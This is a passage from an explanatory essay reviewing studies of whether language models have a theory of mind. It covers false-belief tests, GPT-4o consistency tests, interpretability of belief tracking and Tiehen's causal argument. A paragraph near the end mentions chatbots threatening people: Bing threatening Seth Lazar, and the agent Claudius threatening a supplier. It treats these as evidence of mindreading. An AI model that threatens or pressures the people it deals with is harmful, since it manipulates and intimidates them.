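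Models scored higher on later tests. Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and irony, but worse at noticing when a character had said something tactless. In a study by Street and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about beliefs nested six deep (what one person thinks another wants a third to believe, and so on), compared with 82 per cent for people. But people may struggle with these questions more because the sentences are long and hard to keep track of than because they have trouble understanding minds. If so, GPT-4's higher score doesn't show that it understands minds better than people do.

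### The same answers or the same method

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the claim that a model has a theory of mind. The claim may mean that the model gives the same answers as people on the test's stories, or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. A still stronger claim is that people and the model both use a theory of how mental states cause behaviour, and run it backwards to infer mental states from behaviour, as in inverse planning.

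Hu and colleagues think that researchers who report success have mostly shown that models give the same answers as people, while those who report failure have mostly tested whether models compute those answers as people do. This distinction resolves only part of the dispute, because GPT-3.5's answers about the transparent bag differed from people's and so also count against the claim that the answers match. Failures on altered stories are evidence about the computation because two processes of the same kind should still agree when someone changes the story in an unexpected way.

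They also warn that developers may use published test questions to update their models. A model can then do better on those questions without handling other questions any differently. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a newer model's success on them would be weak evidence of theory of mind.

### GPT-4o's predictions and inferences

Muchovej and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and tried to avoid comparing it with people. They reasoned that any theory of mind a model has, even an unusual one, should be coherent, abstract and consistent.

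To test coherence, they described Jason's situation to GPT-4o in 243 ways, covering every combination of what he liked, what he believed and what the containers held. They compared the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket" with the predictions of a set of rules for rational choice, and with those of simpler rules that ignored beliefs, desires or the effort of walking. GPT-4o's answers fitted the full set of rules best. The test was fairly easy, since "box" is the right answer 85 per cent of the time. But the full rules also fitted better than a rule of always choosing the box, so GPT-4o's answers depended on more than the distance.

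The test of abstractness used a second setting with the same logical structure. A visitor to a foreign film festival must choose between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The visitor has likes and dislikes, and beliefs about whether each film is an action film or a romance. Every version of Jason's problem has a counterpart in this setting, so someone who applied one theory to both should give matching answers. The table shows how well GPT-4o's answers in one setting predicted its answers in the other, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

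| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

The third test, for consistency, compared GPT-4o's predictions with its own inferences. Suppose it had predicted Jason's walking to the basket with the probabilities in the earlier example. If we told it that Jason believed the basket held oranges and that he walked there, it should be about 95 per cent confident that he wanted oranges. GPT-4o's inferences didn't follow from its predictions. Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient test, which required only that GPT-4o predict the action it was explaining from the beliefs and desires it had inferred. It fell short on that too.

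Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from a single causal model of minds. The low correlation for likes is good evidence of this, but some of their other claims are too strong. They describe GPT-4o's predictions and inferences as "unrelated", but a lack of near-perfect agreement shows only that they are not closely related. People might also fall short of near-perfect agreement, and the study compared GPT-4o with ideal rules rather than with people who had done the same tasks. A mindreader with one consistent theory could also reasonably predict different choices in the two settings, since many people would walk fifty steps to avoid an orange but would sit through a romance rather than wait another 85 minutes.

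Several generations of models have followed GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models of its time to do no better, but left open whether larger ones might develop a theory of mind or just become more socially skilled without one. Their method would work well for testing newer models, because anyone can invent a new setting with the same structure that wasn't in any model's training data.

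### Keeping track of who knows what

Researchers can also look inside a model while it answers. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues did this with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, using very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answered 95.7 per cent of such questions correctly, and seems to have done so in four steps.

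1. The network marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, object and drink, and marks Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's mark and the cup's mark alongside the coffee's own.
3. At the end of the question, it has copies of the marks for Carla and the cup. It matches these to the pair stored at "coffee" and retrieves the mark for the second drink.
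4. It uses that mark to find the second drink in the story, and answers "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. To test this account, they ran the model on the same story with Carla's sentence first, then copied its activity at the two drink words into a run on the original story. They matched beer with beer and coffee with coffee, so only the marks changed. A model that relied on the words themselves should still have answered "coffee". When they copied activity in the middle layers, the model answered "beer", as their account predicts.

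If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla is doing, the network produces another mark for this and uses it to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows. Without such a sentence, the right answer to a question about what Bob believes about the cup is that he doesn't know.

These steps don't depend on particular names or drinks, so the model can't just be recalling stories like Sally's. But Carla is right about her cup, and answering the question about her requires little more than remembering who filled what. Even when one character can't see the other, she is ignorant rather than mistaken. The way the model tracks who can see whom comes closer to mindreading, and it would be useful to know whether the same steps work when Bob secretly replaces Carla's coffee.

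### Whether models simulate

None of this shows whether language models simulate the characters they read about. Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind*, looked for signs of simulation in two other open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. Aoki and Kawahara rewrote each story so that it happened to "you", leaving out whatever the character didn't know. They reasoned that if a model works out Noor's belief by simulating her, its activity while processing her story should contain something like its activity while processing the version about "you".

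They fitted a simple mathematical map from the first kind of activity to the second. Then they altered the model's activity on Noor's story until, under this map, it resembled the activity for a version in which "you" see the swap. A model that was simulating Noor should now answer that she believes the pitcher holds almond milk. As a control, they made the same kind of change using a version in which "you" don't know about the swap.

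For Llama, the first change reversed the answer in at most 23 percentage points more of the stories than the control did, and for Qwen the most was 20. If simulation fully explained the answers, the figure should be close to 100. Aoki and Kawahara claim only that simulation may be part of the explanation, but even this claim is generous. They had about 40 test stories for each model, so the best results amount to eight or nine stories, and these were the highest results from 176 combinations of layer and strength. Most of the other combinations had little or no effect.

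A larger effect would not have settled the matter either. In both versions of the story, someone thinks a pitcher holds oat milk, and a network that applied a theory might represent that belief the same way no matter whose it was. A model also may not treat "you" as itself. It has never held a pitcher, and may work out what "you" believe just as it works out what Noor believes.

Prompts can make a model do something more like simulation. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) first asked a model to list the events that a character knew about, then gave it only those events and asked the question. On the false-belief questions in one set of Sally-Anne stories, this raised GPT-4's score from 25.5 to 87.75 per cent, while asking it to reason step by step raised the score only to 74.25. On another set, GPT-4 already scored 89 per cent and rose only to 92. With GPT-3.5, the method worked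 much less well when one prompt asked for both steps.

The second step is close to Goldman's version of simulation. With the swap removed from the story, the model can give its own answer about where the object is, and that answer will match what the character believes. But to remove the right events, the model must first work out what the character saw. The method therefore helps a model keep its own information out of the answer, as quarantining does for people, but much of the mindreading happens in the first step.

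Researchers were still working on such prompts in 2026. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026) write the start of the model's answer themselves, using words about putting oneself in the character's place. They do this because, they say, language models have not yet reached human performance in theory of mind.

### When a model's own knowledge gets in the way

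Models also make mistakes that look like egocentric errors. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked people and ten models to put a number on how sure a speaker was. If Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, a reader has only the word "likely" to go on. If she believes it is likely that Lima is the capital of Peru, the reader also knows that she is right, but this shouldn't change the reader's estimate of how sure she is.

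When the reader couldn't know whether a statement was true, seven of the ten models came closer to the typical human answer than individual people did. When the statements were well-known facts or plain errors, the models' agreement with the typical answer fell by 4.3 points on average, and people's by only 0.9. On a scale of 0 to 100, the six best models rated a speaker as 7 points less sure when what she said was false than when it was true. When she used the word "possible", the gap was almost 50 points.

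Similarly, if a user writes that a backup may have failed, a model with information that it succeeded might treat her as less worried than she is. A similar leak occurs in the earlier example of Alice and the omelette, where a character acts on information given only to the network.

As with people, such errors don't show that the models simulate. A model might instead apply the sensible generalisation that people are usually surer of true things than of false ones, and give it too much weight when the speaker has already said how sure she is. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may make the error less often.

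### The argument that models lack a causal theory

Some philosophers think no test score could show that an ordinary language model understands minds. Tiehen argues for this view in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl’s work on causes and correlations.

Tiehen illustrates Pearl's point with church records from Murcia in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, a day was 71 per cent more likely to be rainy if the church had held prayers for rain during the month before. The economists who studied the records don't think that the prayers worked. Droughts led people to pray, and in that region a long dry spell also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation,

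P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain),

where "do" means that someone intervenes to bring about the prayer rather than just observing it. The records alone are compatible with either explanation. Pearl holds that nothing can learn causes from correlations unless it starts with some assumptions about causes.

Tiehen argues that language models don't have a theory of mind, because they learn only correlations between pieces of text, and a theory of mind is a theory about causes, including the principle that beliefs and desires together cause actions. He thinks they pass the tests by learning how words such as "belief" and "pain" go together with other words. A child can't see Joanna's pain and has to infer it as the cause of her crying, whereas a model can read the word "pain" in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain."

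Tiehen also concludes that a model that writes "It is raining" hasn't asserted anything, although the sentence has a meaning in English. On a view that goes back to the philosophers Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson, to assert something is to try to give a listener a belief by getting her to recognise that you are trying to do so. A speaker with no concept of belief can't do that. Tiehen extends the argument to speech acts in general, so if he is right, Lemkin's agent didn't really apologise either.

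The best reply to Tiehen is that models learn from more than correlations. A list of dates for prayer and rain doesn't show what causes what, but the training text also includes people's explanations of such lists and reports of experiments in which somebody intervened. Most people who know that the prayers in Murcia didn't bring rain also learned it by reading. Tiehen could answer that they understood what a cause was before they read about it, perhaps from pushing things over as infants. But current models have also learned from the results of their own actions. In reinforcement learning, a model intervenes by changing a line of code, and the test then passes or fails. In preference alignment, it writes something to a person, and training adjusts it according to whether she liked what it wrote. This might teach a model only what pleases people and nothing about what they believe, but the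 model would still have learned from the effects of what it did.

The lookback study also counts against Tiehen's account of how models pass the tests. The researchers could change Llama-3-70B's answer about Carla by changing a mark that recorded who had done what, so the model did not reach that answer just by associating "believes" with other words. Keeping such a record falls well short of having a causal theory of minds, and the results with GPT-4o support Tiehen on that point. Tiehen also sets simulation aside. Someone who predicts what Clara will decide by running their own decision process needs no theory of what causes decisions, so a model that simulated might read minds without one.

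Tiehen's other argument concerns what models do outside tests. If they understood minds, he says, we would expect them to use that understanding constantly to get what they want, by lying, pleading, bargaining and threatening. He discounts a threat that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023, because the chatbot did nothing further and had no clear aim. He would presumably also discount the shopkeeping agent Claudius's threat to find another restocking service. He accepts that regular lying in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence of a theory of mind than any test score.

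Tiehen's position has the virtue that such evidence could count against it, but the lack of threats is only weak evidence for it. Developers reward models for being helpful and honest, and a kind person who understands others very well doesn't threaten them. She is more likely to use her understanding to explain something in terms her listener already knows, so researchers should look for that in models too.

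### What a test score means

When a four-year-old passes the Sally-Anne task, psychologists conclude that she can keep track of beliefs. They assume that a child who couldn't would usually point to where the toy really is. Someone who draws the same conclusion about a model that passes is assuming that its answers have causes similar to a child's. A user makes the same assumption when he reads "I panicked" and concludes that the agent panicked.

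How strongly a pass supports the ability to track beliefs depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely those with the ability are to pass than those without it. Suppose that 90 per cent of those with the ability pass, children and models alike. Suppose also that 10 per cent of children without it pass, but 80 per cent of models without it do, because they have read so many similar stories. If we start out thinking the ability is as likely as not, a pass should make us 90 per cent confident that a child has it, but only 53 per cent confident that a model does. These figures are invented, but they show how a good test for children can be almost useless for models.

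Hu and colleagues offer a way out of Kosinski's dilemma by analogy with the mirror test, which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that would not make the test any less valid for children.

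Researchers don't always check for such shortcuts. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 studies of theory of mind in language models. Almost all the studies included a check for problems that a person could notice in the questions, but fewer than half included one for patterns that only a machine might exploit. One simple check is to give a model the possible answers without the story. If it still chooses the right one more often than it would by chance, the questions contain clues to the answer.

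Part of the charge of anthropocentric bias is that low scores are also easy to misread. If a child who understood the questions got only a quarter of them right, we would doubt that she could tell what other people know. GPT-4 did about as badly in the experiment by Wilf and colleagues, but when the researchers first asked it to list what each character knew, it did so well enough to get most of the questions right.
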